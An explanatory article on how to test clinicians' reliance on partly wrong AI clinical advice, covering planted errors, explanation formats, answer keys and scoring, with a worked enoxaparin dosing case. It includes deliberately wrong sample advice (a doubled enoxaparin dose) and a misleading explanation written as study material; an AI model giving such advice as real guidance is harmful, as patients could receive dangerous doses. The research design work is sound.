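# Testing clinical decision support with partly wrong AI advice

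## What partly wrong advice is and why it is tested

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, who remains the clinician's responsibility. American regulators similarly describe it as software that gives healthcare professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment and lets them review the basis for those recommendations, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

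The description covers very different tools. Drug alerts are among the most common. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software shows a warning if the drug interacts with another one on the patient's chart. Other systems mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, or estimate a patient's risk of dying under each of several treatments. The newest are large language models, programs that generate text and can draft a whole management plan from a description of the patient. According to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 66% of American physicians now use them.

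Advice is partly wrong when at least one component is right and at least one is wrong or missing. A component is any part of the advice that can be checked separately, such as the diagnosis, the drug, the dose or a warning. For a simple urinary infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to come back. A plan with the right test and antibiotic but no advice on coming back is partly wrong. A drug alert concerns one prescription, and a reviewer can usually call it right or wrong, but a management plan contains many claims. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 possible actions for 100 cases that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists, about 42 per case, and physicians rated whether each action's benefit outweighed its harm.

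Partly wrong plans can be common even when the software is good. In *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025), an assistant for cancer care proposed 2,971 workup items (the tests and checks that precede treatment) for 100 patients, and the reviewing clinician changed 4.5% of them. Most of those changes (4.2% of all items) corrected errors by the software, and the rest were mistakes by the clinician. At an error rate of 4.2% per item, close to half of all fifteen-item plans would contain at least one error if errors occur independently.

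Clinicians often follow only part of the AI's advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomized trial, included an expert review of 1,000 encounters in which a language model had raised its most serious alert. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of them, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They did not necessarily keep the right parts. The experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions across all 1,000 encounters to be clinically unjustified, although the experts had rated more than nine in ten of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

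### Four kinds of fault

A plan can be partly wrong in four ways, and they make different demands on the person who reads it.

- A wrong value: the drug suits the patient, but the dose, frequency or duration is wrong, as when a plan gives gabapentin at well above its licensed maximum dose.
- A missing item: the plan starts spironolactone for heart failure and leaves out the blood test for potassium.
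- A wrong item in a sound plan: the plan orders sensible thyroid tests and also prescribes levothyroxine before the results are in.
- Right advice with a wrong explanation: the plan correctly avoids a drug because of poor kidney function, but gives as its reason an allergy that the patient does not have.

The gabapentin dose comes from *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study that inserts errors into medical answers one at a time. The thyroid case comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), where the AI made the error itself. The doctor in that case rejected the early prescription, adopted the AI's suggestion to measure free T4 (a thyroid hormone), and ended with a better plan than either the doctor or the AI had started with. Researchers hope for this behavior, but we can't tell from one illustrative case how common it is.

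Missing items are probably the hardest to notice, because there is nothing on the screen to doubt. Omissions of appropriate actions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI-generated plans. Their strict automated scoring often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but did not state it, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

Correct advice can come with a wrong explanation that does not affect its accuracy score. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases for *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*. The language model's recommendation matched the treatment guideline in 95% of cases, but the reviewers found incorrect content in the explanation in three cases and clinically important information missing in six. They agreed with the recommendation overall in only 65%. *Boundary-stratified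 safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a benchmark on kidney disease, counted 33 factual errors about pharmacology in the models' reasoning across 100 cases, including an invented cross-reaction between sulfonamide drugs.

### Commission, omission and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It can lead clinicians to make two kinds of error. A commission error is doing something wrong by following the advice, and an omission error is failing to do something necessary because it was missing from the advice. Wrong values and wrong items can cause commission errors, and missing items can cause omission errors.

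In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe from lists of medicines, each of which contained one drug that was dangerous for the patient. In some scenarios, the software warned of the dangerous drug. In others, it gave no warning about that drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, the students worked without alerts.

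The students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% with the faulty software. With false alarms, they withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without alerts. They made these errors even though the instructions had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and a drug reference was available on the same screen. The students were not yet practicing doctors, so these results don't show whether experience protects against such errors.

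An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a small study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to flag was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI.

Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A clinician who avoids both shows appropriate reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this from trust. Trust is an attitude that people report in questionnaires. A doctor may distrust a system and still follow its advice, so researchers have to observe reliance, which is behavior, case by case.

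With partly wrong advice, both failures can occur in the same decision. A doctor who rejects a whole plan because of one bad dose avoids over-relying on that dose but under-relies on the rest of the plan. Doctors can also choose a plan close to the recommended one. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians advice on two linked components, the volume of fluid and the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). When a single recommended plan was poor, many physicians chose a plan one step away from it, and these neighboring plans were far more often optimal than plans further away. Recording only whether physicians accepted or rejected the advice would not capture these adjustments.

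### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is whatever the system shows to support its advice. For images, it is often a heat map (or saliency map) that colors the regions that most influenced the result. For predictions from patient records, it is often a list of influential variables. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each variable raised or lowered the patient's prediction. Some systems show similar past cases. Language models give reasons in text, and many clinical products add citations to guidelines or articles.

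In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three text formats for AI advice on radiologists: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a step-by-step account of how the findings lead to one diagnosis. The two longer formats ran to about 200 words, three times the length of the first, so they take up more of a busy reader's time.

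Most of these explanations do not show the computation itself. Sánchez points out that heat maps and variable lists are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and that two methods can contradict each other about the same result. A language model's stated reasoning can also be better or worse than its conclusion. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* includes one case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer and another in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one. A clinician who finds a fault in the explanation has therefore not necessarily found one in the advice, and a recommended dose may be wrong even if the reasons for it look sound.

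### The basic test

Most experiments on reliance follow the same sequence.

1. The clinician reads a case, usually a vignette (a written patient case), sometimes with images or test results.
2. The clinician records a decision without any advice.
3. The advice appears. In some cases it is right throughout, and in others it contains a planted error, which the researchers put there on purpose so that they know the right answer. Some participants also see an explanation, and the researchers decide at random who does.
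4. The clinician decides again, and may keep the first decision, replace it or change part of it.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this order, in which participants decide, see the advice and then decide again. But most of those studies recruited novices, so the method is better established than its results for doctors.

Researchers record the clinician's decision before showing the AI's advice so that they can separate influence from agreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) identifies the informative cases as those where only the clinician or only the AI was right at first. A clinician who was right can keep their decision or give in to the wrong advice, while one who was wrong can accept or refuse the correction. If the first decision already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the clinician relied on the advice.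 When a decision has several components, they have to compare each one separately. Suppose a doctor first prescribes the right drug at the right dose, and the AI then recommends the same drug at twice the dose. If the doctor's final prescription has the doubled dose, the doctor over-relied on the AI for the dose, but researchers can't tell whether the doctor relied on it for the choice of drug.

Some studies drop step 2 because writing down an answer first may change how people read the advice. These studies then need an unaided arm, meaning a group or phase in which clinicians decide without the AI's advice. Spitzer and colleagues used a separate group of radiologists for this, while Sivaraman and colleagues withheld the advice from each physician on one randomly chosen case.

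### Why the AI's accuracy does not settle the matter

Tests need to include clinicians because the AI's accuracy does not carry over to the people who use it. Sánchez describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic vignettes. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a two-point difference that chance could easily explain.

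Clinicians can do better than a weak system's advice, just as they can gain little from a strong system. In the sepsis experiment, always following the single recommended plan would have led to the optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions, but the physicians who saw those recommendations chose it in 56.3%. Sivaraman and colleagues could not show that this was better than working unaided (47.1%).

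An overall score for the clinician and the AI together is not enough to judge explanations, because it combines how often clinicians accept right advice with how often they resist wrong advice. Suppose the AI's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases and wrong in 20, and clinicians accept 80% of the right advice and resist half of the wrong advice. If each of these choices leads to a correct decision, they get 64 plus 10, or 74, cases right. Now suppose an explanation makes all the advice more convincing, so that clinicians accept 90% of the right advice and resist only 40% of the wrong advice. The total rises to 72 plus 8, or 80, even though clinicians catch fewer of the AI's errors.

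Explanations can improve people's overall use of AI advice without helping them reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was laid out. The whole gain came from trials with right advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no detectable difference. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants who saw similar examples as explanations took up more correct advice but were less able to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong.

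Researchers can test whether an explanation helps clinicians resist wrong advice only in cases where the advice is wrong, and a good system produces few of these. At the cancer assistant's error rate, a clinician would read about 24 items for every real mistake, and many of the mistakes would be trivial. Researchers therefore plant errors. Participants may then see far more errors in a test than they would at work, so the results need careful interpretation.

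Medical research has used such cases less than one would expect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with health professionals. Thirteen analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Of the 13 studies that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

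There are three competing views of why the record is mixed. The first, which Spitzer and colleagues support, is that explanations help clinicians catch errors, because a clinician who can see the reasoning can check it against medical knowledge. The second is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is correct, so clinicians accept more of both the right and the wrong advice. The third is that explanations make little difference to trained clinicians, who judge the advice mainly by what they already know about the patient and the disease.

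## How the test cases are built

A test case consists of a patient record, advice about that patient, an answer key for each component of the advice and, in most studies, an explanation. Researchers write these before any clinician takes part, and their choices can decide the result. An explanation can't help clinicians catch a planted error that they would all spot at once anyway, or one that nobody can catch because the record lacks the facts that expose it.

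### Choosing a task and fixing the right answers

The task needs several components that reviewers can check separately, and it should be hard enough that clinicians working alone get some of them wrong. Prescribing is suitable because reviewers can answer many questions about doses and interactions from a drug's label (the prescribing information a regulator has approved).

In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg has a new blood clot in a leg vein. Her creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast her kidneys filter blood, is 24 mL/min, roughly a quarter of a healthy young adult's. She takes ibuprofen for mild knee pain. The AI recommends enoxaparin, an injected drug that keeps clots from growing.

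| Component | The AI's advice | Answer key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Deep vein thrombosis of the leg | Same | Right |
| Drug | Enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is acceptable | Right |
| Dose | 70 mg every 12 hours | 70 mg once daily | Wrong value |
| Ibuprofen | No mention | Stop it, or monitor closely | Missing item |
| Follow-up | Clinic visit within a week to plan longer-term treatment | Same | Right |

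The AI's wrong dose is a standard treatment dose for patients with better kidney function. Canadian prescribing information for Lovenox, a brand of enoxaparin, gives 1 mg/kg every 12 hours as one of two treatment doses, according to Health Canada. The body clears the drug more slowly when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, as PDR's *Lovenox enoxaparin sodium* notes, and the US label in *enoxaparin sodium injection* (2025) calls for a dose adjustment below that level. The adjusted US dose for treating a thrombosis is 1 mg/kg once daily. This woman should get 70 mg a day, but the AI's plan gives her 140 mg.

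The ibuprofen is less clear-cut. It is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and NSAIDs impair clotting. Meitheal's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection*, a manufacturer's safety summary, lists NSAIDs among the drugs that raise the risk of bleeding around the spine when patients on enoxaparin have spinal procedures. Under the label text in *enoxaparin sodium injection*, prescribers can either stop drugs that raise the risk of bleeding before starting enoxaparin or monitor the patient closely, including with laboratory tests. An answer key that accepted only stopping the ibuprofen would mark a doctor wrong for choosing close monitoring.

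That choice also limits what the rest of the advice can contain. If the AI's follow-up plan included frequent blood counts and checks for bleeding, failing to mention ibuprofen might not be an error. The follow-up in this case is therefore a plain clinic visit, and the patient takes ibuprofen only for mild knee pain. Most doctors would want to stop ibuprofen anyway in a patient with such weak kidneys, but researchers should check this with a panel before relying on it.

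The answer key should mark enoxaparin as acceptable and give credit for reasonable alternatives. Some doctors would choose unfractionated heparin at this level of kidney function, because the kidneys play a smaller part in clearing heparin. The key should also record which version of the enoxaparin label it uses, since manufacturers revise their labels. One version, FDA's *Enoxaparin Sodium injection* (2026), took effect on 6 February 2026.

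Many clinical questions have no recorded correct answer. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI advice on the treatment of badly injured children, where doctors must decide within minutes whether a child needs a transfusion or brain surgery. They started from 28 real cases in which a statistical model put the child's risk near the middle of the range. A surgeon and an emergency physician independently judged from the charts whether a transfusion had been necessary, and the researchers dropped four cases on which the two disagreed. For brain surgery, the answer key was whether the child had had the operation. This is a weaker standard, since the treating doctors may have made the wrong decision.

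Scoring whole management plans requires many more judgments. For their NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions on each of 100 cases, then merged the resulting 17,278 options into a final list of 4,249. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists in the relevant field, rated every option on a nine-point scale without seeing each other's ratings. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, 3 or less means the doctor should not, and anything between is uncertain.

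The physicians also rated the potential harm of omitting each appropriate action, or of carrying out each inappropriate one, as mild, moderate or severe. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only when all three raters chose that level. For 95.5% of the options rated appropriate or inappropriate, the three appropriateness ratings fell within three neighboring points of the scale. Researchers can use such ratings to choose which errors to plant. They can remove an action whose omission all three experts rated as severely harmful, and avoid actions rated uncertain, where a clinician who disagrees with the answer key may have good reasons.

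### Which errors to plant

Planted errors should resemble the errors that AI systems make. In the first version of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, published in December 2025, omissions made up 76.6% of the errors across 31 language models. In the 2026 version, which covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The higher figure doesn't mean that omissions have become more common, because it covers severe errors in a different group of systems.

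These results are a strong reason to include missing items among the planted errors. An experiment that planted only wrong doses and wrong drugs would leave out the most common way language models' plans fail. Missing items can also do a lot of harm. Wu and colleagues scored a plan that recommended no action as having more potential for harm than the plans of any language model they tested.

There are two reasons not to copy the 80% figure exactly. First, many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which doctors may add from habit without the AI's help. A missing warning about ibuprofen is a better test than a missing reminder to book another appointment. Second, Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models, so a test meant to represent the best current systems also needs a fair number of wrong actions.

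Missing items are harder to interpret than wrong values. The AI's advice is the obvious cause if a doctor first writes 70 mg once daily and then changes it to twice daily, but a doctor whose plan omits ibuprofen after the AI left it out may never have thought of it. In a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those who consulted GPT-5.4 often omitted appropriate actions even when it had recommended them. Researchers who plant omissions therefore need to know how often clinicians leave out the same item without any advice.

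The thrombosis case has one error of each type, so researchers can see whether a doctor who catches the wrong dose also notices the ibuprofen. But the two errors may affect each other. A doctor who finds the wrong dose may become suspicious and check everything else, or may feel that the checking is done. To separate these effects, researchers also need a version with only the dose error, one with only the omission, and one with neither.

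### How hard the error is to find

Researchers should rate an error's severity and its obviousness separately. A tenfold overdose is severe, and most doctors would notice it. For a patient who needs half the usual dose of enoxaparin, the usual dose can also cause serious bleeding, but it looks familiar. Severe errors matter most to patients, but researchers can learn the most about explanations from moderately obvious errors. Clinicians catch these some of the time, so an explanation could raise or lower the rate.

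The trauma study shows how much the choice of cases can matter. In each vignette, participants made decisions about both blood and surgery, and the child's risk was usually borderline for only one of them. The odds of a correct decision were 5.76 times as high when the risk was clearly high or low as when it was borderline. Mastrianni and colleagues chose borderline cases because advice could make the most difference in them. They also note that explanations may work better on difficult tasks, where reading them is more likely to be worth the effort. A study with easy cases could therefore find no benefit from explanations that would help with harder ones.

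The patient record offers a direct way to adjust the difficulty. In the easiest version of the thrombosis case, the record gives the creatinine clearance of 24 mL/min next to the prescription. A harder version gives only the woman's blood creatinine, 2.1 mg/dL, among other test results. The doctor then has to estimate the clearance, usually with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for women is:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

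This patient's estimated creatinine clearance is (140 − 78) × 70 × 0.85 / (72 × 2.1), or about 24 mL/min. A third version of the case leaves out the kidney results. Doctors could not then know that the dose is wrong, so the test could at most measure whether they ask for the missing result. If researchers count accepting the advice in that version as over-reliance, they are blaming doctors for a gap in the record.

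A small change to the record can also make the advice right. NDCList's *FDA Label for Lovenox* recommends no dose adjustment for patients with a clearance between 30 and 80 mL/min, though doctors should watch them for bleeding. If the woman's clearance is 45 mL/min, the twice-daily dose is correct. Researchers can give all the doctors the same advice but show half of them the record with a clearance of 24 and the other half the record with 45. Doctors who check the kidneys would do well on both records, while those who lower every dose as a precaution would do well only on the first.

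Access to reference works affects how to interpret a missed error. If doctors can't consult the label, those who accept the wrong dose may not know the 30 mL/min threshold. If they can, those who accept it either didn't look it up or missed the relevant line. Earlier research that Lyell and colleagues review found that people who check less tend to follow wrong advice more, but that some follow it even after opening all the information that contradicts it. It is therefore useful to record whether each doctor opened the reference and for how long.

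Written cases also make the relevant facts easier to find than they are at work, because someone has already selected them. Researchers have planted unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit as well, where conditions are closer to those of real care.

### An earlier model for drug errors

Lyell and colleagues applied most of these choices in an electronic prescribing experiment that predates today's language models. Each of the 120 medical students prescribed for nine patients, one for each combination of three alert conditions (none, correct and faulty) and three levels of difficulty. The simple scenarios had three medicines to prescribe and six pieces of information that could interact. The complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. The third set of scenarios was otherwise simple, but the software interrupted the students with a dose calculation that they had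 to finish before continuing.

Four hospital doctors, a trainee in clinical pharmacology and two pharmacists advised on the scenarios, and a senior physician reviewed them independently. Each of the nine scenarios had one medicine that was unsafe for the patient under all circumstances. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The panel chose the other medicines to be clearly safe.

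The researchers then randomly assigned the nine scenarios to the nine conditions for each student. The same patient therefore appeared with correct alerts for some students and faulty ones for others, which prevented an unusually hard scenario from distorting one condition. They also varied the order, including whether the scenarios without alerts came first or last.

The faulty software gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one. In these counts, it increased some kinds of missed error more than others.

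| Unsafe prescriptions that students missed | No alerts (324 scenarios) | Correct alerts (338 scenarios) | Faulty alerts (356 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 57 | 7 | 116 |
| Wrong dose | 55 | 9 | 72 |
| Interaction between drugs | 28 | 7 | 60 |
| Same kind of treatment twice | 19 | 5 | 29 |
| All | 159 | 28 | 277 |

With faulty alerts, students missed about twice as many wrong drugs and interactions as without alerts, while missed dose errors rose only from 55 to 72. A likely reason is that students already missed many wrong doses without alerts, which left fewer for the faulty alerts to make them miss. The nine scenarios did not divide evenly among the four kinds of error, so the rows can't show which kind is hardest to catch. But the pattern matters for the thrombosis case, which has both a wrong dose and an interaction, because the same AI could have quite different effects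 on how often each is missed.

False alarms had a larger effect than missing alerts, although the students could check each one in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a drug reference they could open directly from the alert. They had instructions to trust the handbook if it conflicted with the software. Students who overrode a false alarm often cited the handbook, so it contained the information they needed.

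The students also occasionally overrode correct alerts, often because the patient was already taking the drug or because the drug treated the patient's condition. A test with only faulty alerts would have missed these errors.

Later studies can avoid some weaknesses in this design. The missing alert and the false alarm always occurred together, so the false alarm may have contributed to the missed error. It gave the students something to investigate and may have led them to think the software had checked the whole list. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the missing alert. The software was also wrong in half the scenarios where it was active, although the students had heard that it was highly accurate.

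Neither complexity nor interruptions had a detectable effect on automation bias. Without alerts, students missed 45.8% of errors in simple scenarios and 48.3% in complex ones. Lyell and colleagues concluded that the two levels of complexity may have been too similar, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether difficult cases increase over-reliance.

Of the students' 1,049 prescribing errors, 314 were unrelated to the planted errors, and most of those were copying mistakes. Researchers who count all errors together would mix these with errors caused by the advice.

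### Writing right and wrong explanations

Alerts come with a short reason, but a language model can write a paragraph in support of any dose. When the advice is wrong, researchers who test explanations have to decide whether to write a faithful explanation, which gives the real basis for the advice, or a misleading one, which gives false support for it.

With planted errors, no computation lies behind the wrong dose, so the researchers have to invent one. In the thrombosis case, suppose the system calculated the dose from the woman's weight and never looked at her kidney results or her other medicines. A faithful explanation could then read:

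> Enoxaparin is an established treatment for leg vein thrombosis. The dose of 1 mg/kg every 12 hours is based on her weight of 70 kg and applies to patients with a creatinine clearance of at least 30 mL/min. The system did not use her kidney results or her medication list.

A misleading explanation for the same advice could read:

> Enoxaparin is an established treatment for a leg vein thrombosis. The dose of 1 mg/kg every 12 hours is based on her weight of 70 kg, and moderate kidney impairment does not call for a lower dose. Her current medicines are compatible with enoxaparin, so none of them needs to change.

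Each version is about 50 words long and begins the same way, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from length or tone. The misleading version is partly true, because the label does recommend the usual dose for patients with moderate kidney impairment, but the woman's clearance of 24 mL/min counts as severe. A doctor who remembers the general rule may accept the explanation without checking which group she belongs to.

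The faithful version includes the threshold of 30 mL/min, which some doctors won't know. If they then catch the error, the cause may be this one fact rather than the account of how the system reached its advice. A fair comparison would give all the doctors the threshold, for instance in a label extract beside the case. The last sentence of the faithful version also nearly reveals the error, and few real systems report so clearly what they ignored. Researchers could test a version without that sentence.

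To study explanations properly, researchers need to vary the advice and the reasons separately, which gives four combinations. For the dose, they could look like this:

| | Right reasons | Wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right dose:** 70 mg once daily | Her clearance is below 30 mL/min, so her body removes the drug more slowly. | She is 78, and older patients need half the usual daily dose. |
| **Wrong dose:** 70 mg every 12 hours | This dose is for patients with a clearance of at least 30 mL/min. | Her kidney impairment is moderate and needs no lower dose. |

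Real systems can give the right dose with wrong reasons, as the physicians' reviews of language models' treatment advice showed. In this example, according to the label text in *enoxaparin sodium injection*, doctors should monitor older patients for bleeding, but the lower dose is due to the patient's kidneys. A doctor who notices the false reason may reject a correct dose. Researchers can detect this under-reliance only if they include such cases.

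A comparison group sees the same advice without an explanation. Different views of explanations predict different results for the wrong dose. If explanations expose errors, doctors should catch more of them with the right reasons than with no explanation. If explanations persuade people whatever their content, doctors should catch fewer with either set of reasons. If trained clinicians mostly ignore explanations, all three groups should catch about the same number. Researchers have also varied the correctness of explanations in an experiment with chest X-rays.

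Many studies don't vary the advice and its explanation separately. They pair correct advice with correct reasons, and wrong advice with the reasons that led to it. This is realistic if the explanations come from a working system. But if researchers write the explanations and keep them all faithful, every wrong recommendation includes a clue to the error. The study would then overestimate how much explanations help with language models, which can produce fluent explanations that have little to do with how they reached the answer.

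The choice of explanation can reverse a study's result. Suppose doctors catch the wrong dose 50% of the time without an explanation, 65% of the time with the faithful one and 35% of the time with the misleading one. Testing these same doctors, a study that used only faithful explanations would report a gain of 15 percentage points, and one that used only misleading explanations would report a loss of 15. A study that used equal numbers of both and averaged the results would find no effect.

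### How many cases are wrong, and in what order

If the AI is wrong too often, participants stop trusting it and the test no longer resembles the use of a good system, but if it is rarely wrong, there are too few errors to analyze. The trauma study used an error rate between these extremes. Its 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care physicians, and a nurse practitioner, from six American hospital systems. Each watched 12 short videos in which a voice described an injured child, and decided during the video or in the 30 seconds after it whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

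Three of the videos came with no AI support. Three had a display that collected the patient's findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. The other six had the same display and, at the end, two recommendations, one about blood and one about surgery. Nine of these 12 recommendations were correct, the same 75% accuracy that earlier experiments had used. Mastrianni and colleagues wanted enough errors to study over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. They placed the three wrong recommendations only in borderline decisions, where a real system might plausibly fail. They told participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes, but not how often.

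The team analyzed 816 decisions, after excluding one physician who had technical problems. With the display and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the display alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no clear difference between the two kinds of AI support, so it is uncertain how much the recommendations added to the display.

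Among the decisions with recommendations, the researchers found no effect of whether the recommendation was right or wrong (p = 0.47). This is weak evidence that experienced clinicians resist wrong advice, because most of the decisions could not test that. The recommendations appeared only after the voice had finished, and in about a third of these decisions the participant had already answered and moved on to the next patient.

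The AI's recommendation was wrong in 102 decisions, and participants saw it in 71 of them. They answered correctly in 36 of these, answered incorrectly in 34, and ran out of time in one. In 26 of the 34 wrong decisions, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. Two participants switched to the wrong answer afterwards, and in the other six decisions the participant gave a first answer only after seeing the advice. The AI could therefore have led participants into an error in at most eight decisions. In some of the other 26, the advice may have stopped a participant from correcting a mistake, but the data can't show this.

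The late timing was realistic, because in an emergency a system gets its information at the same time as the team and can't recommend much until the examination is finished. But a study designed mainly to measure reliance would need to keep participants on the page until they have seen the advice, or exclude decisions made without seeing it.

Having few errors also limits how precisely a study can measure differences. Suppose researchers repeated the trauma study with 34 participants who each saw all three wrong recommendations, and showed explanations with half of these. This would give 51 decisions with an explanation and 51 without. If clinicians follow wrong advice about 40% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 19 percentage points, even if every decision were independent. Doubling the errors to six per participant would reduce it to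 about 13 points, but the AI would then be wrong half the time. Recruiting more clinicians avoids this problem but costs more.

The share of errors affects participants' behavior as well as precision. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people caught fewer failures when the automation was more accurate. If this holds for clinicians, a test in which a quarter of the advice is wrong will make them look more vigilant than they would be with a system that fails once in 50 cases. Participants may also guess that some of the advice is deliberately wrong.

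The order of the cases also affects how much participants trust the AI. Researchers can start with several cases where the advice is correct, so that participants come to trust the AI before its first error, much as they would after using a good system for a few weeks. Lyell and colleagues took a milder approach, showing the alerts working properly in an instruction video and presenting the scenarios in random order. A participant who catches an early error may examine all the later advice more closely.

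A study that starts with cases where the AI's advice is correct mainly measures how people respond to a failure they don't expect. A study that randomizes the order gives an average over trusting and suspicious participants. Both designs are acceptable, but researchers should not compare their results as if the tests were the same. If a study always puts the errors at the end, participants may also miss them because they are tired, which can look like trust in the AI. One remedy is to give everyone correct advice first and then randomize the position of the errors in the remaining cases.

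### Piloting and debriefing

Before the study begins, clinicians who will not take part in it should work through the cases without advice. This reveals errors that everyone catches, errors that no one catches, and answers wrongly marked as mistakes in the answer key. The pilot clinicians can then read the advice and explanations and say whether they sound like a real system's output, because a planted dose that no system would give makes participants suspicious of everything else.

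Mastrianni and colleagues ran four pilots, two with medical students who knew trauma care and two with advanced practice providers (a group that includes nurse practitioners). They used the pilots to choose the 30-second limit, which put participants under pressure but left them time to answer most questions. Four people can reveal a confusing screen or a bad time limit, but they can't establish how hard an error is to catch. If half of all doctors would miss an error, there is a 6% chance that all four pilot doctors catch it. Lyell and colleagues might have learned from a larger pilot that their complex scenarios were barely harder than the simple ones.

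Researchers also need to plan what they will tell participants afterwards. The prescribing students believed they were evaluating a system under development, and Lyell and colleagues debriefed them at the end. Before the debriefing, researchers should ask how accurate the AI seemed and whether participants suspected planted errors, because the answers are much less reliable once participants know about the errors. Researchers in the trauma study asked participants how accurate they thought the system was and how they had used the recommendations. Eighteen said they had taken the recommendations into account, and 12 said they had ignored them.

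The debriefing should then go through every planted error and give the right answer. A doctor who accepted the twice-daily enoxaparin might otherwise remember it as suitable for a patient with a clearance of 24 mL/min. It is safer to correct the errors at the end of each session than to wait until everyone has finished, because doctors may treat such a patient the next morning. Some researchers may prefer to wait so that early participants can't warn their colleagues about the errors, but they can ask participants not to discuss the cases instead.

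## How clinicians' responses are scored

Each doctor gives two plans for every case, one before seeing the advice and one after. Researchers score these plans to find out whether an explanation helped. The simplest score records whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. This is adequate for a single drug alert, but it can rank doctors in the wrong order when the advice is partly wrong.

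### Three responses to the same plan

In the thrombosis case, the AI's plan has the right diagnosis, drug and follow-up, but it doubles the daily dose of enoxaparin and leaves out the ibuprofen. Suppose three doctors read it. Doctor A accepts everything. Doctor B sees that the dose is too high, stops trusting the plan and discards it, so the patient goes home with the right diagnosis but no anticoagulant and no follow-up visit. Doctor C lowers the dose to 70 mg once daily, keeps the rest, and doesn't think of the ibuprofen.

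The harm weights in this table are illustrative. A real study would take them from a panel of specialists.

| | Illustrative harm weight | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10 | Right | Right | Right |
| Drug | 10 | Right | Missing | Right |
| Dose | 6 | Wrong | Not scored | Right |
| Ibuprofen | 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Follow-up | 1 | Right | Missing | Right |
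| **Accept or reject** | | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Components right** | | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| **Weighted harm** | | 9 | 14 | 3 |

Accept-or-reject scoring treats rejection as the right response because the plan contains errors. Doctor B therefore gets full marks, even though an untreated clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Doctor C gets the same mark as Doctor B if the researchers count any change as rejection, or the same mark as Doctor A if they count keeping most of the plan as acceptance.

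Scoring by component distinguishes the three doctors, but the researchers must set some rules before they see the data. For example, Doctor B prescribed no enoxaparin, so there is no dose to score. Counting the dose as wrong would penalize the same decision twice and lower Doctor B's score from one in four to one in five.

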